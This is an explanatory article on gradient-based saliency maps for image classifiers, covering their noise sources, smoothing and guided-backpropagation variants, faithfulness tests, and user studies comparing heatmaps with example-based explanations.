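# Gradient-based saliency maps for image classifiers, their sharper variants, and how they compare with example-based explanations

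## What the two kinds of explanation show

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for it, usually with a confidence score. Current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers inside, so nobody can tell from reading the program why a photograph got its label. Researchers have developed several kinds of explanation. A saliency map marks the parts of the photograph that matter to the prediction. An example-based explanation shows training images, which are the images the network learned from.

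Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested both kinds of explanation on users. One test photograph shows a bird, apparently a bee eater, that the classifier wrongly labels "lorikeet". It is an adversarial image, meaning that the researchers changed its pixels very slightly to make the classifier fail. Each user saw the photograph, the label and the confidence score, and had to decide whether the label was right. Some users also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay that highlighted the bird. Others saw three photographs of real lorikeets from the training collection, the closest matches to the input by the network's internal measurements. Lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that bee eaters lack, so anyone who compares the pictures has a reason to reject the label. The heatmap gives no such reason, because it only highlights the bird.

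This is a single picture that the researchers chose to illustrate a result. They found that, on adversarial photographs of dogs, both heatmaps and examples of similar images tended to make users agree with the classifier's mistakes. To see why either kind of explanation might help or mislead, the reader needs to know roughly what the classifier computes.

### From pixels to a class score

A computer represents a photograph as an array of numbers. A grey image has one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A colour image has three per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size for these networks, has 150,528 numbers.

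A convolutional network processes this array in layers. Each layer slides small filters across the array. At every position, it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the results. A filter three pixels wide and three high has 27 weights on a colour image. It uses the same weights at every position, so a filter that responds to an edge in one corner responds to the same edge in any other. The network learns these weights in training.

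Two simple operations come between the filters. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of multiply-and-add layers would be equivalent to a single one, so the extra layers would add nothing. Max-pooling shrinks the array by keeping only the largest number in each small window, which discards some information about exactly where a feature was.

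The last layer produces one number for each class the network knows. This number is the class score, also called the logit. A further step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

where $S_c$ is the score of class $c$ and the sum runs over all classes. The difference between score and probability matters for explanations. Suppose a network knows only two classes and gives "lorikeet" a score of 5 and "bee eater" a score of 3. The probability of "lorikeet" is then about 0.88. If some change to the photograph lowers the bee eater score to 1, the probability of "lorikeet" rises to about 0.98, although the lorikeet score has not moved. An explanation of the probability would mix evidence for lorikeets with evidence against bee eaters.

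*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which proposed gradient-based saliency maps for convolutional networks, used the class score rather than the class probability. The paper explains this choice in a related experiment that generated images the network would rate highly for a class. An image can reach a high probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes. The researchers also tried using the probability in that experiment and found the resulting images less clear.

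### Following the score back to the pixels

The gradient of the class score gives, for each number in the image, the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The computer calculates the gradient by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer from the output backwards. In training, the computer uses backpropagation to find how the network's error depends on each weight, then adjusts the weights. For a saliency map, it leaves the weights fixed, starts from a class score instead of the error, and continues the calculation back to the pixels.

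A toy network shows the steps. Let the image have two pixels, $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, and let the network have two internal units and one class score:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b) = 5, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a) = 0, \qquad S = h_1 + 4h_2 = 5$$

The backward pass starts at the score, which depends on $h_1$ with weight 1 and on $h_2$ with weight 4. The second unit's input is negative, so its ReLU is off, and a small change in the pixels will not switch it on. No gradient passes back through it, despite its larger weight. The first unit is on and has weight 1 in the score, so the gradient for each pixel is that unit's weight on the pixel, which is 2 for $a$ and −1 for $b$. Raising $a$ from 3 to 3.1 raises the score from 5 to 5.2, which matches the gradient.

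The same rules hold in a full-sized network. During the backward pass, a convolutional layer applies its filters flipped, as Simonyan and colleagues describe. A ReLU passes the gradient only where its input was positive in the forward pass. A max-pooling layer sends the gradient only to the position in each window that held the largest value. Computing a whole map takes a single backward pass, so the method is very fast. The plain gradient map shows how large the gradient is at each pixel.

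A gradient describes how the classifier's score responds to small changes in one image, and it may not predict the effect of large ones. In the toy network, the gradient for $b$ is −1, but raising $b$ from 1 to 4 increases the score to 6, because the second unit switches on along the way. Extrapolating from the gradient would have predicted a fall of 3, to 2. A saliency map therefore does not show what would happen to the score if the bird's head vanished.

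### Where in this image, and which other images

A saliency map shows which parts of an image the class score is sensitive to. Simonyan and colleagues described the bright pixels as the ones that need to change least to affect the score most, and added that one can expect such pixels to lie on the object. The first claim follows from the mathematics, but the second is a guess about the classifier and is wrong if the classifier relies on something else in the picture.

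A map also doesn't show *what* matters at the place it marks. If the bird's wing is bright, the wing's colour, its outline or the texture of its feathers may have affected the score. Nguyen and colleagues found that their heatmaps of dogs often covered a broad region of the body without picking out any feature that would tell one breed from another.

Example-based explanations instead show which known images the classifier treats as similar to this one, or which ones shaped its prediction. Similar images are close together in the network's feature space. Every image produces a set of internal numbers as it passes through the network (5 and 0 in the toy network), and these numbers serve as coordinates for measuring the distance between two images. The lorikeet photographs were a nearest-neighbour explanation with three images, or 3-NN. Other methods estimate which training images most influenced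 the prediction, and an influential image need not look like the input.

Examples do not show where in the image the resemblance lies. When three lorikeets appear beside a photograph, the viewer has to work out whether the resemblance is in the beak, the plumage or the branch the bird is sitting on, and needs some knowledge to do it. With the adversarial dogs, the neighbours often belonged to a breed almost identical to the true one, and lay users could not tell the two apart.

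The choice of photographs clearly matters a good deal, and three collections come up again and again in this research:

- ImageNet has over 14 million photographs in more than 20,000 categories, according to Birchfield, but most work on classifiers uses a subset of 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images.
- CIFAR-10 is much smaller: Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, lists 60,000 colour images, each only 32 pixels square, in ten classes, with 50,000 of them for training and 10,000 for testing.
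- Stanford Dogs covers 120 breeds, which differ little from one another; Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues, in *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*, counted over 22,000 images, while the dataset's page on Hugging Face gives 20,580.

The photographs in Stanford Dogs come from ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories include all 120 breeds. Nguyen and colleagues could therefore use one classifier for both familiar everyday objects and dog breeds, which most people don't recognise.

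### Liking, helping and faithfulness

People who call an explanation "good" may mean that users like it, that it improves users' decisions, or that it is faithful, meaning it reflects what the classifier computes. Evidence that an explanation meets one of these standards is often weak evidence that it meets another.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which most participants preferred the kind of explanation that helped them less. They looked at photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave them recommendations, a quarter of which were wrong. In one half of the session, each recommendation came with four photographs of similar meals, and in the other half with a list of the ingredients that the AI had supposedly recognised. Of the 65 people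 who saw both, 63% preferred the AI with the ingredient lists. When the recommendation was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with the example photographs and 48% of the time with the lists. When it was right, their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two.

The preference also depended on the task. When Buçinca and colleagues asked a different group to predict the AI's decision instead of making their own, 62% preferred the examples. The researchers suspect that people who have to study the explanations favour the kind that takes less effort, while people who only have to judge the meal can skip the explanation and trust the recommendation. Because the study compared examples with ingredient lists rather than saliency maps, it does not settle whether saliency maps or examples are better. It does mean that asking people which explanation they prefer is a poor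 substitute for counting their correct decisions.

That experiment did not test faithfulness, because it used no real classifier. With a real classifier, a faithful explanation can look worse than an unfaithful one. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), a study of how people use explanations, includes a classifier that relies on the background, snow or grass, rather than the animal. Snow is a spurious cue here because it accompanies the label in the training photographs but is not part of what the label means. A faithful map would highlight the snow, and a user who did not suspect the fault might well conclude that the map was broken. A neat outline of the animal would look more sensible but misrepresent the classifier. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) accordingly treats intelligibility and faithfulness as independent criteria.

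Faithfulness is also the hardest of the three to measure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define it as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input, and prove that established tests of it can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these tests come from work on text but are easy to apply to images. One keeps only the part that the explanation marks and checks whether the classifier's output holds up. The other deletes that part and checks whether the output falls. If a photograph shows two dogs, and either is enough for the label "dog", a map that marks only one does well on the first test, because that dog is sufficient, and badly on the second, because the other dog is still there. The tests check different claims about the classifier,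 so calling a map faithful means little without saying which test it passed.

Shanklin and colleagues restrict their analysis to explanations that score or select parts of the input. The standard for judging example-based explanations is less clear. The three lorikeets may be the nearest lorikeets in feature space, and to that extent the display is accurate. But the software retrieved them after the classifier had computed its score, so the retrieval played no part in the score. The software also searched only training images of the predicted class, so it could not have returned a bee eater, however close one was.

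*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* takes the position, which it acknowledges is contentious, that an explanation must be faithful to be useful. Results from Nguyen and colleagues cast doubt on this. They showed some users heatmaps from the classifier, and others a heatmap from separate software that finds whatever object stands out in a photograph and has no access to the classifier's prediction. They measured human-AI team accuracy, the share of cases that a person decides correctly when shown the classifier's output and any explanation. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, automatically accepting or rejecting labels by the confidence score was right 80.79% of the time. People who saw the confidence score but no heatmap did 4 percentage points better, and people with a heatmap did roughly 6 to 8 points better, including those whose heatmap had nothing to do with the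 classifier. Those users rejected labels more often than others did, which helped when the label was wrong. Better decisions with a heatmap are therefore not evidence that the heatmap is faithful.

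## The plain gradient map and why it looks noisy

Researchers used gradients to explain predictions before convolutional networks took over image classification. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed to explain a single prediction by the gradient of the class probability. If $p(x)$ is the probability that a classifier gives to the positive one of two classes, the explanation for an input $x_0$ is the vector

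$$\eta(x_0) = \nabla p(x)\big|_{x = x_0}$$

with one entry for each input feature. The sign of an entry shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows how strongly.

One demonstration used measurements of iris flowers. The classifier had to distinguish the species *versicolor* from *setosa* and *virginica*. Petal size mattered most, but in opposite directions, because setosa has smaller petals than versicolor and virginica has larger ones. A single ranking of features for the whole dataset would have missed this, because it is the same for every flower.

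### From a linear score to a map

Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to convolutional networks in 2013. Their derivation starts from a classifier much simpler than a network, whose class score is linear:

$$S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$$

Here $I$ is the image written as a column of numbers, $w_c$ holds one weight for each number, and $b_c$ is a constant. A pixel's importance for class $c$ is the magnitude of its weight, which is the same for every image.

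A deep network's score is far from linear. Close to one particular image $I_0$, however, a linear function approximates it, and the first-order Taylor expansion supplies that function:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\bigg|_{I_0}$$

The weights $w$ are now the gradient of the class score at $I_0$, so each image has its own. A colour photograph has three of them per pixel, while the map needs only one value. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three:

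$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's row and column and $k$ runs over red, green and blue. If the derivatives at a pixel are 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1, the map has 0.7 there, and a viewer can't tell which colour mattered or in which direction. For their published pictures the researchers also computed maps for ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph and averaged them, so even the original maps were probably somewhat smoother than a single gradient.

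### Sensitivity is not contribution

A network with two pixels, each between 0 for black and 1 for white, is enough to show what such a map measures. Let the score be

$$S = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5)$$

At $(0.8, 0.3)$ only the first unit is on. The score is 1.0 and the gradient is $(2, -2)$, so the two pixels are equally bright in the map. At $(0.8, 0.6)$ the second unit is also on and adds 1 to the derivative for $x_2$. The score is 0.5 and the gradient is $(2, -1)$, so the first pixel is twice as bright as the second.

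Suppose we now black out one pixel of this second image at a time. Setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.1, a change of 0.4. Setting $x_2$ to 0 raises it to 1.6, a change of 1.1. Blacking out $x_2$ therefore changes the score almost three times as much, even though $x_2$ is half as bright in the map. The map is still correct, because it measures only the effect of tiny changes in pixel values. Methods that multiply the gradient by pixel values try instead to measure how much of the score each pixel accounts for.

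In the example, the score's derivative with respect to $x_2$ also jumps from −2 to −1 as $x_2$ rises past 0.5, even though the score changes continuously and nobody could see the difference between greys of 0.49 and 0.51. A full-sized network has a vast number of these jumps, so two photographs that look identical can have visibly different gradient maps.

### Class score or class probability

Baehrens and colleagues took the gradient of a probability, and Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient of the class score. The two can produce different maps. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, worked out how they are related. For a pixel value $x$, their formula comes to

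$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

The sum is the average of all the class scores' gradients, weighted by the classes' probabilities. A pixel that raises every class score by the same amount has a value of zero in a map of the probability but may be bright in a map of the class score.

The drawback of using the probability is that its gradient almost disappears when the classifier is nearly certain. $P_c$ is then close to 1, so the weighted average consists almost entirely of the class's own gradient, and the difference in the brackets is close to zero. Baehrens and colleagues had already noted that their explanation vector is zero wherever the probability is flat. With two classes, the gradient of the probability equals $P_c(1 - P_c)$ times the difference between the two score gradients. That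 factor is about 0.105 when the lorikeet score is 5 and the bee eater score is 3, and about 0.018 when the bee eater score falls to 1. Even if both score gradients stay the same, the gradient of the probability shrinks to about a sixth of its size because the classifier is more certain.

The class score avoids this but has another weakness. Adding the same quantity to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if that quantity depends on the pixels, it changes the gradient of every score. Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities for every image and still have different saliency maps for their class scores. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with Grad-CAM, a method that builds a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer. The network was deliberately altered so that every class score included an extra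 term tied to one corner of the last pooling layer. For a photograph with a soccer ball, the alteration badly distorted the heatmap of the class score but did not change the heatmap of the probability.

Lerma and Lucas recommend using the probability, except for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the choice as still debated and gives another reason to use the probability in Grad-CAM, which is that subtracting the maps of rival classes removes regions that belong to other objects. However, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which tests whether maps find a trigger planted in the image, reports that gradient methods located it better with class scores, though their results varied considerably between the two options. Most methods use the class score. The choice depends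 partly on whether the user wants the map to include evidence against rival classes.

### Turning numbers into a picture

How you turn gradient values into colours also has a surprisingly large effect on how noisy the map looks. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) discuss two such choices in *SmoothGrad*.

The first choice is whether to keep the gradient's sign or take its absolute value. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the digits are always white, so a positive gradient means that brightening that pixel would raise the class score. In photographs, an object can be lighter or darker than its background. A white ball on a dark background would have a positive gradient and a dark ball on a bright background a negative one, although both are evidence of a ball. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. The backdoor benchmark also found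 that gradient methods needed absolute values to do well.

The other decision is how to handle outliers. A few pixels in a gradient map usually have values far above the rest. If the largest value is a hundred times the typical one and sets the top of the brightness scale, a typical pixel gets a grey level of 2 or 3 out of 255, and the whole map looks black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile, which in a map 224 pixels square makes about 500 pixels equally white and brightens the rest. This makes both the object and the speckle around it easier to see. The same gradient can therefore look almost black in one paper and speckled in another.

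### Finding objects with a noisy map

A noisy map can still be useful for finding objects. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, which required a box around the object, although their network had been trained only on image labels, without boxes. They took the brightest 5% of pixels in the map as examples of the object and the dimmest 30% as examples of the background. A colour-segmentation program, GraphCut, then labelled every pixel as object or background, and they drew the box around the largest connected region of object pixels. They repeated this for each of the network's five most likely classes.

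The method had a top-5 error of 46.4%, the share of test images for which none of its five guesses was right. The winner, which was trained on boxes, had an error of 29.9%. The group behind the method had also trained a system on boxes for the previous year's challenge, which used the same images, and that system had an error of 50.0%.

That is an impressive result for a network that was not trained to locate objects, but it is harder to say how much of it is due to the map. The researchers added colour segmentation because the map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object. The segmentation needs only a rough starting point, so stray bright pixels did limited harm. The classifier also had a top-5 error of 17.7% on the validation images on classification alone. The challenge rewarded finding the object, regardless of what the classifier had relied on.

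### Competing accounts of the noise

In the gazelle photograph with which Smilkov and colleagues open their discussion, bright pixels lie scattered over the whole picture, and they match the parts a person would pick out only roughly. Researchers have offered several accounts of this, and more than one may be true:

- The scattered pixels really do matter to the classifier, so the noise is information.
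- The gradient fluctuates sharply between images that look the same, as in the two-pixel example, and its value at any one image is partly an accident.
- The score has saturated, meaning that it has levelled off, so an important feature has a small derivative and does not stand out.
- The network's architecture adds a pattern of its own, whatever the image shows.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, objected that people had built one method after another on such hypotheses without testing them rigorously. (They also added a hypothesis of their own, that irrelevant features pass through the ReLUs and carry gradient back with them.)

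Kim and colleagues tested the idea that the noise is informative by replacing the upper left corner of each CIFAR-10 training image, 10 pixels by 10, with random values. The corner then had no connection with the label, and the trained network's accuracy hardly changed, yet its saliency maps were regularly nonzero there. They concluded that saliency maps can be misleading, but warned that irrelevant features may not cause all of the noise.

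The maps still measured sensitivity accurately. The network was sensitive to a corner that held no useful evidence, and the maps showed this. They would mislead only a viewer who takes brightness as a sign of useful evidence.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, defend the view that the noise is real. They argue that a ReLU network is full of abrupt transitions, sometimes bases its predictions on individual pixels, and has a grainy gradient for that reason. To test this they trained networks that differed only in how sharply the ReLU bends. The smooth version is

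$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right)$$

which approaches the ordinary ReLU as $\beta$ grows. With this function in the two-pixel network, the derivative for $x_2$ would slide from −2 towards −1 instead of jumping. The researchers measured how much of each gradient map consists of fine detail, and across three datasets and ten training runs for each setting, the amount rose with $\beta$. For one network trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the measure was 0.390 with ordinary ReLUs and 0.202 with smooth ones. So a large part of the graininess came from the function the network had learned, and the researchers removed it without touching the method of explanation.

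They also propose the "explanation gap" to measure what a smoother method loses. In practice, this is the change in fine detail compared with the plain gradient map. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image, had a gap of 0.104 on the ReLU network and only 0.005 on the smooth one. But the gap doesn't show whether the fine detail is worth keeping, because it is zero by definition for the plain gradient map and larger for any method that removes detail, even useless detail.

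### How downsampling prints a checkerboard

The explanation based on network architecture has the most concrete mechanism. Convolutional networks shrink the array as it passes through the layers, and both common ways of shrinking it leave a grid pattern in the gradient.

Max-pooling with two-by-two windows sends each window's whole gradient back to the position of its largest value. If a window contains 3, 7, 2 and 5, the gradient goes to the position of the 7. After the backward pass through one such layer, at most one position in each block of four has a nonzero gradient. Average-pooling would have given each of the four positions a quarter of the gradient.

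A strided convolution shrinks the array by moving its filter two pixels at a time instead of one. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, give a small example, an image 16 pixels square in which every value is 1, and the filter

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With a stride of two, the filter's positions never overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights. The gradient of the summed output is 1 at three pixels in every block of four and −1 at the fourth. Because the image is uniform, this pattern must come from the filter and its stride. With a stride of one, every pixel away from the edge would be multiplied by all four weights and have the same gradient, 2.

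Larger filters overlap unevenly. A filter three pixels square with a stride of two covers some pixels once, some twice and some four times. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* describes the same kind of pattern in pictures generated by neural networks, which run a similar operation forwards to enlarge an image. In the extreme case, a single-pixel filter with a stride of two skips three quarters of its input. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that two widely used networks, ResNet34 and ResNet50, contain such layers, and that only a quarter of the positions receive any gradient through them.

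### The evidence from frequencies

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured the noise in saliency maps from real networks using the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies describe broad patches and high frequencies describe detail that changes from one pixel to the next, so a speckled map has a lot of high-frequency power. Across 1,000 images, maps made from gradients had more high-frequency power than maps made by altering the image and recording how the output changes.

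The researchers then followed the gradient backwards through a ResNet50, layer by layer. High-frequency power jumped wherever the network shrinks its feature maps and stayed roughly level in between. An untrained ResNet50, with random weights, showed much the same jumps. This control is the strongest evidence that the jumps come from the architecture, because the untrained network has learned nothing that could cause them.

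Replacing the shrinking steps with average-pooling greatly reduced the effect. In the ResNet, this replaced both strided convolutions and max-pooling, so the result does not separate the two causes. The result was similar in VGG16, an older network that shrinks its array only by max-pooling. Moving the pooling window one pixel at a time also added less high-frequency power than moving it two, but moving it four pixels added no more than moving it two.

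Muzellec and colleagues tested whether removing the gradient's high frequencies loses useful information. They used the gradient to predict the network's output for slightly altered images, once with the full gradient and once with the high frequencies removed. The two versions had similar errors, while gradients made of zeros, noise or shuffled values did clearly worse. The researchers concluded that the high frequencies carry little information and count as noise.

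Mehrpanah and colleagues appear to disagree with this because the two groups mean different things by noise. If max pooling discards a pixel's value, a tiny change to that pixel has no effect on the score, so a zero in the map is correct. The checkerboard accurately shows the network's sensitivity, but it has nothing to do with the bird. There is good reason to remove it when studying which features of the bird matter, but not when studying exactly how the network responds to individual pixels.

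### Filtering the gradient

*Saliency Strikes Back* reduces the noise with FORGrad, a low-pass filter that removes every frequency in the gradient above a cut-off. If the cut-off is too high, the speckle stays, and if it is too low, the map blurs. The best value differs between networks and explanation methods, so the paper chose it separately for each combination, using 1,280 ImageNet photographs.

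They chose the cut-off that gave the highest score on a combined test. In one half of the test, software adds pixels to an empty image in the order of their importance in the map, and a good map makes the class probability rise early. In the other half, it removes pixels in the same order, and a good map makes the probability fall early. The score is the first result minus the second. On 1,280 other photographs, filtering had these effects on the plain gradient map:

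| Network | Score before filtering | Score after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| ViT, a transformer | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The small gain on the transformer is consistent with the architectural explanation, since that network has no max-pooling. The filter also adds almost no computing time. A hundred filtered maps for ResNet50 took 0.89 seconds. RISE, which repeatedly covers random parts of the image, scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds.

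The improvement on ResNet50 is substantial, but the researchers tuned the filter using the same score they report, though on different photographs. They checked that the score does not simply reward smoothness. Random smooth blobs scored −0.018 and random scattered dots scored 0.041. A different test blanks out random sets of pixels and measures whether the classifier's score drops in proportion to their importance in the map. Filtering made no real difference on this test (0.40 before and 0.39 after). Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the test, on which scattered dots scored 0.31 and smooth blobs only 0.14. The filtered maps also changed less when the researchers added noise to the image, as one would expect of almost any smoother map.

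### Replacing the layers that cause the pattern

Herdt and colleagues addressed the source of the pattern instead of filtering it out afterwards. They worked with hidden-layer maps, which are coarser than the image but finer than Grad-CAM's, and did not change the network's first strided convolution, so their methods do not clean up pixel-level maps.

The simplest of their three methods changes only the backward pass. At each strided convolution, it makes four copies of the gradient, shifts three of them by one pixel (horizontally, vertically, and diagonally), and averages the four. In the toy example, this turns every block of 1, 1, 1 and −1 into a uniform 0.5. A variant does the same in the forward pass, which also changes the network's predictions.

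The most elaborate method builds a surrogate. It replaces each strided convolution with two ordinary convolutions and a smooth, bilinear reduction in size between them. The researchers trained only these new layers, for ten passes through the training data, to reproduce the output of the layer they replaced. They measured noise by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values in a map, and ran insertion and deletion tests like those above, using maps from a related method called DeepLIFT:

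| | Surrogate layers | Changed backward pass | Changed forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in total variation of gradient maps | 12.6% | 19.5% | 21.8% |
| ResNet34 accuracy (originally 73.29%) | 73.12% | 73.29% | 53.25% |
| Change in insertion score (higher is better) | +2.14% | +0.84% | −7.02% |
| Change in deletion score (lower is better) | +11.8% | +16.2% | +44.2% |

The maps that lost the most noise also scored worst on both tests. The surrogate is the best compromise. For a network that detects tumours in tissue samples, the surrogate's maps showed individual cell nuclei where the original network's maps had shown mostly a checkerboard pattern. But the surrogate is a different network, though it nearly always agrees with the original, and its deletion score is clearly worse. Herdt and colleagues suspect that the original relies on fewer pixels because its strided convolutions weight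 some pixels more than others, while the surrogate relies on them more evenly. If they are right, the smoother map hides a real property of the original classifier.

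## Changing the backward pass

Herdt and colleagues changed the backward pass at the strided convolutions. The deconvolutional network, guided backpropagation and rectified gradients are older methods that change it at the ReLU. The maps from these older methods look much cleaner than the plain gradient map, but they are no longer gradients.

### Three rules for the ReLU

Let $z$ be the number that enters a ReLU in the forward pass, $a = \max(z, 0)$ the number that leaves it, and $R$ the backward signal that arrives from the layers above. The rules differ only in the signal $T$ that they pass down:

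$$T_{\text{gradient}} = \mathbb{1}[z > 0]\, R$$

$$T_{\text{deconvolutional}} = \mathbb{1}[R > 0]\, R$$

$$T_{\text{guided}} = \mathbb{1}[z > 0]\, \mathbb{1}[R > 0]\, R$$

$$T_{\text{rectified}} = \mathbb{1}[aR > \tau]\, R$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not, and $\tau$ is a threshold. A layer with four units shows the differences:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
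|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Backward signal | −2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| True gradient | −2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Deconvolutional rule | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Guided rule | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Rectified rule, $\tau = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Unit 1 is on and lowers the score, so its true gradient is −2, but all three altered rules set this to zero. Unit 2 is off, so a small change in its input would not affect the score, yet the deconvolutional rule passes its signal of 3. For the rectified rule, the products of activation and signal are −4, 0, 12 and 0, so with a threshold of zero it gives the same result as the guided rule, though in practice the threshold is higher.

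Zeiler and Fergus proposed the deconvolutional network in 2013 to find out which pattern in an image excites a particular unit in a network. They ran the network in reverse from that unit down to the pixels. Max-pooling has no exact inverse, so they first ran the image forwards and recorded the position of the largest value in each pooling window. They called these records "switches".

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a network without max-pooling, so there were no switches to record. The deconvolutional method then produced no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers. Their explanation is that a unit in a higher layer responds to many different images, so no single pattern represents it and the reconstruction needs information from a particular image. The deconvolutional rule does not use $z$, which carries that information. Guided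 backpropagation does, so the pattern of active ReLUs provides the image-specific information that the switches would have provided.

To compare the methods fairly, Springenberg and colleagues added max-pooling to their network after training, and also tested a second network that had been trained with it. Guided backpropagation gave the cleaner pictures with both networks. The researchers judged the pictures by eye and were aiming for sharpness.

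### Why the pictures become crisp

Many paths through the network connect a pixel to the class score, and some raise the score while others lower it. The plain gradient sums their contributions, and this sum can differ a lot between neighbouring pixels. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, so far more pixels end up at exactly zero. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of the method, points out that a pixel stands out only if an unbroken chain of active units and positive derivatives links it to the output.

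That accounts for the dark background, but not for why the rest looks like a drawing of the animal, with eyes and whiskers in place. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue that the drawing comes from the photograph and hardly depends on the class, which is a problem for the method.

### The image-recovery argument

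A toy layer illustrates the core of the argument. Its input is an image patch of two pixels with values $(1, 0)$, and its four filters are $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. The layer contains each filter twice, once with weight +1 in the class score and once with weight −1. Only the filters $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ respond positively to the patch, so only their units are on.

- In the plain gradient, the two copies of each active filter cancel, and the result is $(0, 0)$.
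- The guided rule deletes the copies with weight −1. It adds $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ to get $(2, 0)$, which is the patch again, only brighter.
- The deconvolutional rule also deletes the copies with weight −1 but keeps the inactive filters, so all four directions cancel to $(0, 0)$.

The guided result is still $(2, 0)$ for a different class that swaps all the +1 and −1 weights. A filter is active only if it points somewhat towards the patch. In a sum of enough active filters with positive weights, the sideways components cancel, leaving the patch.

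Nie and colleagues prove this for a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a layer of class scores. They assume that every weight is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, and that the number of filters $N$ is large. For a patch $y$, filters $w_i$ and class weights $v_i$, the guided signal is then approximately

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(v_i, 0)\, \mathbb{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0]\, w_i \;\approx\; N \frac{c^2}{2\pi} \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

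The right-hand side contains the patch but no information about the class. If the patches have roughly equal norms, adding up the overlapping patches gives back the whole image, except at the border. With the plain gradient, $v_i$ replaces $\max(v_i, 0)$ and averages to zero. The deconvolutional rule lacks the condition on $w_i \cdot y$, so the filters average to zero. Both maps are therefore random noise in this network.

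Accurate recovery depends heavily on the filters being small. Nie and colleagues estimate that around a thousand filters are enough to recover the patches accurately when each filter is three pixels square and has 27 weights. A fully connected layer has to recover the whole image at once. In their experiments, even a fully connected layer with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture of a shrunken photograph than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

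Real classifiers differ from this model in three ways, and the argument gets weaker as it takes them on.

Max-pooling has little effect on the guided rule, but the deconvolutional rule needs it to work well. The values entering a pooling window have already passed through a ReLU, so the largest very likely comes from an active unit. Sending the signal back to that position therefore roughly replaces the check for active units that the deconvolutional rule omits. The replacement is imperfect because a window may contain several active units or none, and Nie and colleagues think this may cause the texture-like pattern in deconvolutional maps.

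Adding layers changes the result little as long as the weights are random. The backward signal reaching the first layer is still approximately Gaussian with mean zero, so the same calculation applies.

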